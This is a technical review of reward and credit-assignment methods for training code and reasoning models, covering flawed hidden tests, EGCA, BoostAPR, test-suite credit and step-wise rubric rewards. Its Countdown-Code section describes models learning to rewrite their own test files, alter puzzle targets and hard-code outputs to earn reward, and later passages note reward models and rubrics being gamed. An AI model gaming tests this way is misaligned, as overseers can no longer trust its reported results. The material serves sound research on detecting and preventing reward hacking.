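One task from the pandas data library is to add a warning when a program uses an outdated feature, but the task description doesn't give the wording. A hidden test requires the exact sentence that the original developers wrote. All eight attempts in one GRPO group added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only this test. The two passing attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The update therefore trains the policy to guess the developers' wording, and penalises four attempts for not using a sentence they were never given.

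The audit also suggests that when every attempt in a group fails under the binary reward, the cause may be a faulty test rather than a hard task. In the sample of original tasks used for training, 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved had a test that rejected correct repairs, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A more finely graded reward would not correct such a test.

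Zhang, Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on original and audited sets of tasks, matched for size and difficulty, with three runs for each. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two software-repair benchmarks. Dropping only the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain on average, because those tasks had hardly influenced training. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved did influence training, and they made up about a fifth of the groups with differing rewards.

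Wrong repairs were also common, making up at least 26.1% of the distinct repairs that passed the tests on the audited tasks. The team added tests that caught about a quarter of these wrong repairs, but the trained model's benchmark scores did not change detectably. This agrees with the small effect that Chuyifei Zhang found. But the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong repairs, so the scores could not have shown whether the model now wrote fewer of them.

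### A policy that can edit its own tests

Interfering with the tests differs from making an honest mistake because the same trick works on every task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a controlled setting for studying this interference. The policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it returns a solution file and a test file. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, by changing the numbers or the target in the solution file, or by rewriting the test file so that the test always passes.

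The training reward consists of a score for passing the returned test and a small score for format. A separate program checks the expression against the original puzzle, but its result is not part of the reward. Reward hacking can therefore be measured exactly as the share of responses that pass the returned test without solving the original puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles. The team then trained the models with SFT before GRPO, using 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed its own test, including the roughly 1.2% that cheated. By the end of GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated without SFT, cheated in over 96% of their responses. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

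Fewer than 200 bad examples were enough for some models to learn to cheat. Their cheating rate was near zero when GRPO began, but training could build on the occasional successes, as it can with a judge's errors.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without SFT, instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

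The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where the models saw up to three tests per problem and the others stayed hidden. After SFT and GRPO, the share of cheating solutions among those that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models cheated mainly by hard-coding outputs. These figures are less certain than the ones for the puzzles because a language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

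Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing the cheating examples before SFT worked best, keeping cheating near zero during GRPO while the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Strict instructions not to touch the tests also suppressed cheating, but real solutions fell to zero. Reducing the reward for cheating brought cheating below 20% and let the model keep improving at the puzzles. Even the largest reduction, however, still gave a cheating response 0.25 points and an honest failure none.

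In this setting the reduction needs no judge, because comparing the returned files with the originals reveals every change. The trainer could also prevent the policy from rewriting the tests by keeping them in a file the policy cannot edit. This would not stop hard-coding, which leaves the tests untouched and can be exposed only with hidden tests. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same puzzles but adds a learned reward for resembling example solutions. Training on the test reward alone quickly led to cheating, while the combined reward nearly eliminated it, even though 10% of the example solutions were cheats.

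## Credit for the lines that decide whether code works

GRPO normally applies one test-based reward to the whole program, so a single wrong character can penalize every correct line. Several methods use execution to decide which lines should get the credit or blame. They still base the reward on test results and mainly change where it is applied.

### Leaving out code that never ran

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used CodeRL's four reward levels and trained with PPO, but its updates excluded every token that the tests had not executed, because code that never ran could not have affected the test results. In one of the paper's examples, the test input ran only 75% of the solution's code.

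StepCoder also has a curriculum. The policy first completes only the end of a reference solution, then larger parts, until it writes the whole program. The table gives the share of a trained 6.7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed all tests on APPS+, a cleaned set of Python problems.

| Training | Passed (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO alone | 31.7 |
| PPO, unexecuted code left out | 34.6 |
| PPO with the curriculum | 35.5 |
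| Both (StepCoder) | 36.1 |

Leaving out unexecuted code added 2.9 points to plain PPO but only 0.6 points once the curriculum was in place. The smaller gain is about 11 problems on a test set of roughly 1,860, and Dou and colleagues report one score per method. The technique also can't distinguish a faulty line from the correct lines around it if they all ran.

### Finding where a failing program goes wrong

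This invented ten-line function should return the largest sum of `k` neighbouring numbers in a list:

```python
def best_window(nums, k):
    if k > len(nums):
        return 0
    total = sum(nums[:k])
    best = total
    for i in range(k, len(nums) - 1):  # should end at len(nums)
        total += nums[i]
        total -= nums[i - k]
        best = max(best, total)
    return best
```

The loop stops one step early, so the function usually misses the last window. If no test uses a window longer than the list, StepCoder would leave out only `return 0` and penalise the other nine lines equally.

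*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) introduces EGCA, a method that finds the fault in a program by running it alongside a correct reference solution. EGCA runs both programs on the input of the first test that the program fails. It records the variables' values after each block of code (about 12 per program on average) and looks for the earliest block where the two runs differ. It then gives the entire advantage to the tokens of that block and none to the others.

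For the list [1, 2, 3, 4] and windows of two, both versions have a total of 3 before the loop and 5 after its first pass. The reference then makes a second pass and reaches 7, while the faulty function leaves the loop and returns 5. The traces diverge when the reference executes the loop body and the faulty function executes its last line, but neither line is wrong. A mechanical comparison could therefore select the wrong line. EGCA gives both traces to a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, to identify the block that caused the difference. In this example, it should choose the loop header.

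EGCA's reward is the share of tests passed, and the advantage is the reward minus the group's average. Suppose the faulty function passes six of ten tests and the other three programs in its group pass all ten. The average is 0.9, so the faulty function has an advantage of −0.3. If it has 100 tokens, 15 of them in the loop header and 5 in the line that never ran, each token gets the following share:

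| Tokens | Even credit | Unexecuted code left out | EGCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop header (15) | −0.003 | −0.003 | −0.02 |
| Other lines that ran (80) | −0.003 | −0.003 | 0 |
| `return 0` (5) | −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty on the wrong bound is now almost seven times as large, but most of the header is correct. If the three correct programs are also 100 tokens long and begin with the same text, each adds 0.001 of credit to every shared token. When credit is spread evenly, these increases exactly cancel the faulty program's penalty. Under EGCA, the correct text `for i in range(k, len(nums)` in the header ends up with a net penalty of 0.017 per token. The method therefore works best when it can narrow the error to a very short piece of code. Kumar and colleagues report that they needed a lower learning rate than usual to keep training stable with localised credit.

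A worse problem arises on hard tasks. If the other three programs pass only two tests each, the average is 0.3 and the faulty function has an advantage of +0.3. EGCA's formula puts all the positive credit on the wrong loop header, so the update makes the bug more likely. Spreading the credit evenly would have strengthened the whole program, most of which is right. Kumar and colleagues describe localised credit only as a penalty and give no rule for positive advantages. A binary reward would avoid the problem, because a failing program would never score above its group's average.

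### When there is no comparable point

Comparing two runs makes sense only if the programs solve the problem in a similar way. EGCA therefore has a language model read the reference and list constraints, such as the kind of loop or data structure to use, and adds them to the prompt. It also compares the structure of each program with that of the reference. Each program then falls into one of four groups:

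| Result | Share of programs | Tokens that receive the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Compile or runtime error | about 8% | Those at the location in the error message |
| Breaks a constraint or differs too much from the reference | about 12% | All, equally |
| Comparable but fails a test | about 35% | Those in the first block that differs |
| Passes all tests and meets the constraints | about 45% | All, equally |

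When EGCA cannot compare a program with the reference, it spreads credit evenly. It has no stated fallback for when the programs can be compared but the language model picks the wrong block. Error messages can also mislead EGCA. If one line sets a variable to zero and a later line divides by it, the message points to the division rather than the line that set it to zero.

The constraints also affect the reward, which is zero for any program that breaks one. If the constraints require a running total, a function that adds up every window from scratch could pass all the tests and still receive no reward. Kumar and colleagues consider such cases rare and suggest skipping the constraints for programs that pass every test.

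### Gains over plain GRPO

Kumar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-6.7B on APPS+ and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP. They compared EGCA with several methods, including CodeRL+, which adds a second training objective about how programs execute. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 65.4 |
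| GRPO | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| CodeRL+ | 81.6 | 67.4 |
| EGCA | 82.1 | 68.9 |
| EGCA, credit on the last difference | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| EGCA, credit on a random block that ran | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| EGCA, locating model with 1.5 billion parameters | 78.9 | 66.1 |
| EGCA, Claude 4.5 Sonnet as locating model | 83.7 | 67.8 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain of 3.1 points over GRPO is about five problems. With one score per method and no repeated runs, chance could account for much of the gain. EGCA's scores for StepCoder (78.7 and 67.0) are also identical to those Dou and colleagues published, which suggests that not every method was rerun.

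EGCA differs from GRPO in its constraints as well as in where it assigns credit, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of location. The ablation that credits a random block is more informative, because it presumably changes only the location. It scored 2.5 and 1.8 points lower than EGCA, so finding the right place seems to matter. The "no localization" ablation has exactly the same scores as plain GRPO, and if it is the same run, it doesn't show how much the constraints contribute.

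EGCA's results also depend on the quality of the locating model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, EGCA did no better than GRPO on HumanEval and worse on MBPP. Kumar and colleagues use this run to argue that the policy did not simply copy the locating model's skill, because the policy scored 78.9% on HumanEval and the locating model scored 70.7%. But the policy had scored 78.6% before training, so the comparison gives little evidence about where any improvement came from.

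### A patch's reward spread over its edited lines

EGCA needs a reference that resembles the failing program, which can be harder to find for real software because repairs vary more. *BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to repair bugs, found that 41% of its model's correct repairs overlapped with the developers' patch by less than half. The method therefore uses past patches to learn which edited lines deserve credit.

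The policy is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is first trained by supervised fine-tuning on working repairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then writes four patches for each training bug, and the test results for these patches are used to train two reward models. The first predicts a score for the whole patch. Its target combines whether the patch can be applied to the code, the share of tests passed and a small penalty for large edits. The second scores each unbroken run of added or deleted lines, called a span.

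Tests do not grade individual spans, so BoostAPR infers the labels. If a patch passes, all its spans count as good. If it fails, the method looks at the stack trace, the list of functions that were active when the test failed, and labels the edited spans on that path as bad. Of 9,248 labels for failing patches, 62% came directly from such traces and 27% from a looser match by function name. The remaining 11% were a uniform default. The line-level model learns to score a good span $\ell^+$ above a bad span $\ell^-$ by minimising

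$$-\log \sigma\big(R_{\text{line}}(\ell^+) - R_{\text{line}}(\ell^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability.

During PPO, a softmax converts the span scores $s_\ell$ into shares of the patch's reward:

$$w_\ell = \frac{\exp(s_\ell/0.5)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/0.5)}$$

Suppose a patch scores 0.8 as a whole and has three spans with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The spans' shares of the 0.8 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so their rewards are 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. BoostAPR divides each span's reward among its tokens. File headers and unchanged lines receive no reward.

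These labels only roughly identify which edit fixed the bug. A passing patch may contain both a real repair and a pointless change, and both are labelled good. A stack trace shows where a failure appeared, which may be far from the defect, as it would be for the missing check in the Intel driver. Reviewers manually checked 50 labels of each kind and agreed with 82% of those taken directly from traces and 64% of those matched by function name.

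Another weakness is that the shares favour the spans that look most useful, regardless of the whole patch's score. If a patch cannot be applied, its target score can be negative, and those spans would then receive most of the penalty.

### How much the line-level model adds

The table gives the percentage of bugs repaired at the first attempt. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from Python projects and Defects4J contains 835 from Java projects. The policy's repair training used only Python.

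| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 11.3 |
| SFT | 23.4 | 14.9 |
| SFT, then PPO with the whole score on the last token | 38.3 | 19.2 |
| The same, score spread evenly over all tokens | 37.6 | 17.8 |
| The same, score spread over larger blocks of the patch | 39.1 | 21.3 |
| The same, score spread by the line-level model | 40.7 | 24.8 |

PPO with a single score per patch produced most of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified. Adding the line-level model raised the score by another 2.4 points there and by 5.6 points on Defects4J. Li, Wang and colleagues also added the model to GRPO, which raised the scores by 2.3 and 3.7 points respectively.

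The team repeated the main comparison with three random seeds and reports a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.6 points for the gain on SWE-bench Verified. This is stronger evidence than Kumar and colleagues offer, though one of the significance tests looks wrong. In the third run, the line-level model repaired 30 bugs that the simpler method did not, but failed to repair 18 that the simpler method did. The paper reports a p-value of 0.049 for this difference, but the standard two-sided test gives between 0.08 and 0.11, depending on the version used.

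Better labels might increase the gain. On bugs that resembled training examples with direct stack traces, the line-level model added 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 on the rest. The two groups have only 312 and 188 bugs, so chance could explain this difference. Giving extra weight to 80 labels that people had checked raised the overall score from 40.7% to 42.1%.

### Whether longer responses make training noisier

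Li, Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to concentrate the reward. Each update follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the policy's parameters should change. Because the estimate depends on which responses the policy happened to sample, it varies from one sample to the next. For one response of *T* tokens with reward *R*, a simple estimate is

$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

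The paper claims that the estimate's variance grows in proportion to $T \cdot \text{Var}[R]$. If so, doubling the response length would double that variance.

The claim fails when every response earns a reward of 1. $\text{Var}[R]$ is then zero, so the formula predicts no noise, but the estimate still raises the probability of whichever tokens the policy sampled, and these differ each time. The proof derives a bound based on $R^2$, then substitutes the variance of $R$. This is reasonable if one first subtracts the average reward, as GRPO does, or an estimate of it, as PPO does, but the estimate in the proof subtracts neither.

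The growth with length depends on a second assumption, that each token adds a similar amount of noise, but the amount depends on how uncertain the policy was about the token. The average squared size of a token's contribution, measured on the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities, is $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, where the $p_j$ are the probabilities of the possible tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens contributes 0.5, and a choice with probabilities of 99% and 1% contributes about 0.02, so about 25 near-certain tokens add as much noise as one evenly split choice. Variance can therefore grow with length, mainly because longer outputs can contain more uncertain choices. File headers and copied lines in a patch are often close to certain, so removing their credit would reduce the noise less than in proportion to their length.

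The argument for concentrating credit has a larger error. The paper gives the example of a 100-token patch with 20 edited tokens and concludes that giving credit only to those 20 makes the variance five times smaller. That is true if each of the 20 keeps a weight of 1. But in BoostAPR the weights add up to 1. If every token contributes equally and independently, the variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights:

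| Weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|
| 1 on each of 100 tokens | 100 |
| 1 on each of 20 tokens | 20 |
| 1/100 on each of 100 tokens | 0.01 |
| 1/20 on each of 20 tokens | 0.05 |

With the same total weight, concentrating credit makes the variance five times larger. The paper compares the first row with a case whose weights add up to 1, so the two updates differ greatly in scale. EGCA also keeps the total credit fixed, which may be why it needed a lower learning rate. Concentrated credit can still improve training if it raises the useful part of the gradient more than the noise, but this depends on finding the right lines and doesn't follow from response length.

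The proof also describes a simpler algorithm than BoostAPR. PPO credits each token for later rewards as well as its own, so a reward on an important line also reaches the lines before it. The line-level model had a moderate measured effect, raising the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio from 1.42 to 1.83 and letting training reach 38.3% after about 200 steps instead of 300. Li, Wang and colleagues did not compare short and long patches, so they have not tested the claim about length.

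### When moving the reward preserves the best policy

Giving a reward earlier can make learning easier, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. In one case, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward again on each lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards without this risk. They assign every state a number called its potential, $\Phi$. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. Each step from a state *s* to the next state *s′* then earns an extra reward of

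$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward loses 1% of its value for each token of delay.

The extra rewards cancel when one adds them up. Over a response of *T* tokens, their discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If finished responses have a potential of zero, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. Every response to a prompt gains or loses the same amount, so the best response stays the best. A policy may earn 0.5 early for a promising start, but it loses it again by the end. For the same reason, the cyclist would gain nothing by returning to the same place.

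*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless more is known about how the environment behaves. More changes are safe for a known task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set. This matters for text, where the environment's behaviour is known because each token is added to the end of the response.

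In BoostAPR, a span's share of the reward depends on all the other spans, including those the policy has not yet written. Its reward is therefore not a function of two neighbouring states, as a potential-based reward would be. Without a discount, this would not change the ranking of patches, because the shares add up to one and every patch would keep its original total.

BoostAPR sets the discount factor to 0.99. Suppose two patches are each 200 tokens long and, for simplicity, each patch's entire reward falls on the token where its most important edit occurs. Patch A scores 0.5 and has that edit at token 50. Patch B scores 1 and has it at token 150.

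| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Discounted value, reward on the last token | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Discounted value, reward on the important edit | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Moving the reward reverses the ranking, so BoostAPR does not meet the condition. A policy could get more reward by writing heavily weighted edits earlier, for example by reordering the files in a patch. Nobody has measured whether this happened. Removing the discount or multiplying the reward at token *t* by $\gamma^{T-t}$ would prevent it.

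Even redistributing a score perfectly would preserve the best policy only for that score. BoostAPR's whole-patch reward model takes the patch but not the bug as input, and PPO uses its prediction in place of new test results. A policy that maximised only this prediction would answer every bug with the same high-scoring patch. A penalty for drifting from the reference model discourages this. In practice, giving the reward model the full bug lowered the repair rate from 40.7% to 38.9%, perhaps because the model then learned to recognise easy bugs.

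The theorem does not apply to EGCA or to StepCoder's treatment of unexecuted code, because both leave out part of the gradient instead of adding a reward. Leaving a token out of the gradient is harmless if changing that token could not have affected the result. That is usually true of code that never ran, but not of every line outside the block that EGCA selects.

### Tests credited for the bugs they catch first

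Measuring what one line contributes to a program is hard because most programs break if a line is removed. Unit tests are easier to measure individually because each can run on its own. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to write a complete test suite for a Python function in one response, and measures what each test adds.

The method makes many copies of the function, each with a small bug, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. A test catches a bug if it fails on the copy containing that bug. The method goes through the test suite in order and credits each test with the bugs that no earlier test caught. It penalizes any test that fails on the original, correct function.

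In an example from the paper, one test is the first to catch 40 of 100 planted bugs, a second is the first to catch 2, and a third is the first to catch none. Their scores are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, which average 0.14. The method subtracts the average from each score and halves the result, giving +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. It then adds each test's result to the ordinary GRPO advantage of every token in that test. One update can therefore strengthen the first test relative to the other two.

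These adjustments cancel out across tests, so Huang and colleagues state that they leave the suite's overall advantage unchanged. Across tokens, however, they cancel only if the tests are equally long. If the first test has 60 tokens and the others 30 each, the adjustments add up to +3.9, which increases the suite's total advantage.

The policy also receives a reward for the whole suite and a bonus for suites that no other in the group beats on both quality and size. The table shows the effect of removing one component from a 4-billion-parameter model, counting at most five tests per suite.

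| Training | Planted bugs caught (%) | Tests correct on the original function (%) | Tests used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.9 | 68.8 | 2.60 |
| Without credit for each test | 41.2 | 77.1 | 3.07 |
| Without the bonus for small suites | 40.0 | 67.2 | 3.21 |

Giving credit for each test raised the share of bugs caught by 8.7 points while using fewer tests. This is a large effect, especially as only 67.8% of the training responses received the credit, because of technical problems in matching tests to tokens. But the credit also raised the share of tests that failed on the correct function, from less than a quarter without it to almost a third with the full method. Each variant has one reported score, from its best checkpoint.

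Although the credit comes from measurement, it depends on the order of the tests. Suppose test A catches 40 bugs and test B catches the same 40 plus one more. If A comes first, it gets credit for 40 bugs and B for one, even though removing A would lose nothing. If B comes first, it gets credit for all 41 and A gets none. Huang and colleagues accept this bias because they want the most useful tests to come first, and the trained policy does put them there. Its first test caught 33.3% of the bugs, more than the first five tests of the strongest competing method (31.3%).

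Running the tests took about 60% of the training time. In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a test's contribution without running it. The model's average F1 was only 0.69, so using it as the reward would replace measured credit with error-prone predictions.

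## Rubric scores given to each reasoning step

To reward individual reasoning steps, a trainer needs people or another model to judge which steps are sound, because a computer cannot run written reasoning as it runs a program. Researchers first tried this in mathematics, where a final answer is easy to check but the reasoning behind it is not.

### Step labels in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It measured how often a 70-billion-parameter model gave a wrong final answer. Annotators also looked for wrong reasoning steps in the solutions to 200 problems that each model had answered correctly.

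| Training and choice of answer | Wrong answer (%) | Flawed reasoning among right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers, majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions, majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, chosen by a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation, chosen by a reward model trained on step labels | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Supervising the reasoning steps hardly changed how often the final answers were right. But the model supervised only on final answers reached more of its right answers through faulty reasoning, although the annotators often disagreed about individual cases.

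The two reward models performed almost equally well. The one trained on final answers even agreed more closely with the step labels than with the answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. Final answers are probably a better measure of reasoning in mathematics than in vulnerability detection, because a model rarely gets the right number by luck but can easily guess a yes-or-no verdict.

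A year later, Lightman and colleagues found a clearer benefit from step labels. They trained a verifier, a model that scores candidate solutions, on human judgements of every step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which summarises the experiment, reports an improvement of about 8% over answer labels. In the closest comparison by Uesato and colleagues, the gain was 0.7 points, but they had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, which may explain part of the difference.

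*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then trained a strong reasoning model using GRPO and a reward for correct final answers, without a process reward model. One reason to avoid a process reward model is reward hacking, and *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites *DeepSeek-R1* for the risk that a policy will learn to exploit a neural reward model, which is easier to fool than a comparison with a known answer.

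### Can outcomes alone be enough?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, object to step labels on theoretical grounds. They consider responses of *H* steps in which every step has a reward, but the learner sees only the total. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, and then uses them to estimate how well any other policy $\pi$ would do. With high probability, the error of that estimate is at most on the order of

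$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of recorded responses, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. *C* measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest factor, across all states and actions, by which the new policy takes an action in a state more often than the policy that produced the data. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from totals instead of step rewards multiplies the data needed by a factor that grows only polynomially with *H*.

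The proof assumes that the true reward function is among those considered, that *C* is not too large, and that a state contains everything relevant to what follows. The last assumption lets different histories lead to the same state, which keeps *C* small.

A language model's state is all the text so far, so different histories never lead to the same state. Suppose the old policy makes ten yes-or-no choices at random and the new one always chooses yes. If a state records only how many choices have been made, *C* is 2. With text, the last state contains all ten choices, so *C* is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and the same error bound requires 512 times as much data. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss models that write token by token.

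The theorem also assumes that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards. This assumption fails when a detector gives the right verdict for the wrong reason, because its steps then deserve less than the outcome reward, and collecting more verdicts would not reveal this.

Jia and colleagues also study step scores that come from outcomes. Math-Shepherd, a labelling method described in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, computes such scores by sampling several continuations from a step and checking how many reach the right answer. Jia and colleagues prove that a trainer can safely reward a step for how much it raises the expected outcome. In text generation, these increases add up to the final outcome minus the expectation at the start, so they leave the ranking of responses unchanged, as potential-based rewards do. Rubric scores have no such guarantee, and rewarding each step with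 the expected outcome itself can make a worse policy look best.

### Rubrics written from right and wrong solutions

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge check every step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In responses with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in responses with the wrong answer, 49.9% were correct. A single score per response would reinforce those wrong steps and discourage those correct ones. Their method, Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), therefore gives each step its own rubric score.

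To write the rubrics, GPT-5 first solves each problem several times. The researchers sort its solutions by whether the final answer is right, and GPT-5 then lists the differences between the two groups. Each rubric has about eight items of four types: steps that a good solution should contain, common mistakes, optional clever approaches, and the correct answer. The rubrics cover 16,560 problems.

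One problem gives $x + 1/y = 3$ and $y + 1/x = 4$ and asks for $xy + 1/(xy)$. The steps in the rubric are to multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to $xy + 2 + 1/(xy)$, and subtract 2 to get 10. The rubric lists forgetting the 2 as a mistake.

The policy must number its steps. During training, GPT-OSS-20B reads each response, decides which rubric items apply and assigns each of those items to a step. It agreed with human annotators about whether an item applied on 89.3% of 664 items. When both assigned an item to a step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

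The expected steps share 0.8 points, the clever approaches share 1 point and the mistakes share a penalty of 1 point. In the example, each of the three expected steps is therefore worth about 0.27. SRaR adds up the points for step *k* of response *i* to get $d_{k,i}$, then compares this total with those for the same step number in the other responses. A token in that step has the advantage

$$\hat{A}_{i} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \text{mean}(d_k)}{\text{std}(d_k)}$$

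Suppose the policy writes four responses to the example, each in three steps. One is right throughout, one expands correctly but slips in the subtraction, and two forget the 2. Leaving out the clever approach, and assuming that the judge assigns the missed items to the expected steps, the advantages are:

| Response | GRPO, all steps | SRaR, multiply | SRaR, expand | SRaR, subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
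| Right throughout | +1.73 | +1.73 | +2.73 | +3.46 |
| Slip in the subtraction | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.42 | −1.15 |
| Forgets the 2 (two responses) | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.58 | −1.15 |

SRaR strengthens the correct expansion in the second response, which GRPO would weaken. It still penalizes the correct multiplication in the three failed responses, because all four responses did it equally well and so the rubric term is zero.

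The comparison works here because the step numbers match. If one response spent its first step restating the problem, SRaR would compare its multiplication with the other responses' expansions. This will happen in practice, since some of the trained model's solutions begin with a step called "Understand the problem".

Xie and colleagues also claim that no response can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, because the rubric scores do not affect the average outcome. But the formula adds the rubric term directly to the advantage. If the judge wrongly credited the expansion in the second response, the tokens in that expansion would get the same +0.42.

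Even a correct rubric judgement does not prove that a step contributed to the answer. Zhang explains that measuring a step's effect requires replacing the step, continuing from the same state and comparing the outcomes. Without this comparison, a judge's score is only a proxy for the step's effect.

### Gains in mathematics

Xie and colleagues compared SRaR with DAPO, a modified version of GRPO that uses only outcome rewards, and with Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), which combines the rubric scores into one number per response. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks.

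| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| DAPO | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| RaR | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SRaR | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Applying the rubric to each step raised the smaller model's average by 3.6 points over RaR, twice RaR's gain over DAPO. The larger model gained about 7 points on each of two benchmarks and less than 1 point on each of the other four. Responses averaged 1.6 to 3.6 steps, depending on the benchmark, so the steps are fairly large.

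The 8B model's average fell to 56.8% when steps were not compared across responses. The policy was then rewarded even for criteria that every response met, and it learned to write its whole solution as a single step that earned all the points.

The evidence that SRaR improves reasoning is weaker than the evidence that it improves answers. On 30 competition problems, all 14 of SRaR's right answers had entirely correct steps, compared with 10 of RaR's 12. If the two flawed solutions were distributed at random among the 26 right answers, both would be RaR's about one time in five.

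SRaR looped less often than RaR, meaning that it kept redoing its work in fewer responses (26.5% compared with 48.1%). Xie and colleagues attribute RaR's looping to reward hacking, because visible checking and rewriting can earn rubric points. But the untrained model looped in 56.8% of its responses by the same definition, and the comparison has no figures for DAPO. RaR's use of self-correcting phrases rose from 1 per response before training to about 25, but training on outcomes alone might also have increased it.

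### The same comparison on code

Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12,000 programming problems. GPT-5 again wrote the rubrics, and unit tests replaced the check of the final answer. The table shows the percentage of problems the trained Qwen3-8B solved.

| Benchmark | DAPO, tests only | RaR | SRaR | SRaR's gain over RaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 40.07 | 40.93 | 41.93 | 1.00 |
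| HumanEval+ | 87.80 | 87.80 | 87.98 | 0.18 |
| MBPP+ | 77.25 | 75.13 | 76.60 | 1.47 |
| TACO | 30.69 | 29.52 | 30.72 | 1.20 |

RaR and SRaR used the same rubrics, judge, problems and training settings. The main difference was that RaR applied the rubric score to the whole response, while SRaR applied it to individual steps. This comparison tests the effect of where credit is assigned more cleanly than EGCA, which also added constraints to the prompt and the reward.

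The comparison with RaR does not fully isolate the effect of giving rubric scores to individual steps, because SRaR also keeps the outcome and the rubric in separate advantages. In mathematics, Xie and colleagues tested a version that merged the two into one number and gave it only to the steps with rubric scores. This version averaged 72.1%, so the separation accounted for about 0.5 points of the 3.6-point gain over RaR. They report no such test for code.

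SRaR's gains on code average 0.96 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Xie and colleagues give one result per method, without repeated training runs or intervals, but two of their DAPO runs in mathematics show roughly how much scores can vary. The runs differed only in whether the model had to number its steps, which Xie and colleagues consider harmless. Their scores differed by up to 3.1 points on a single benchmark, and their averages differed by 0.6 points. That difference in averages is far smaller than SRaR's average gain in mathematics, but not much smaller than its average gain on code.

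The benchmarks are small, which adds to the uncertainty. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so a gain of 0.18 points is less than a third of one problem. Unlike the other scores on that benchmark, SRaR's does not correspond to a whole number of problems, so Xie and colleagues may have scored it differently. MBPP+ has 378 problems. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, more than the reported gain.

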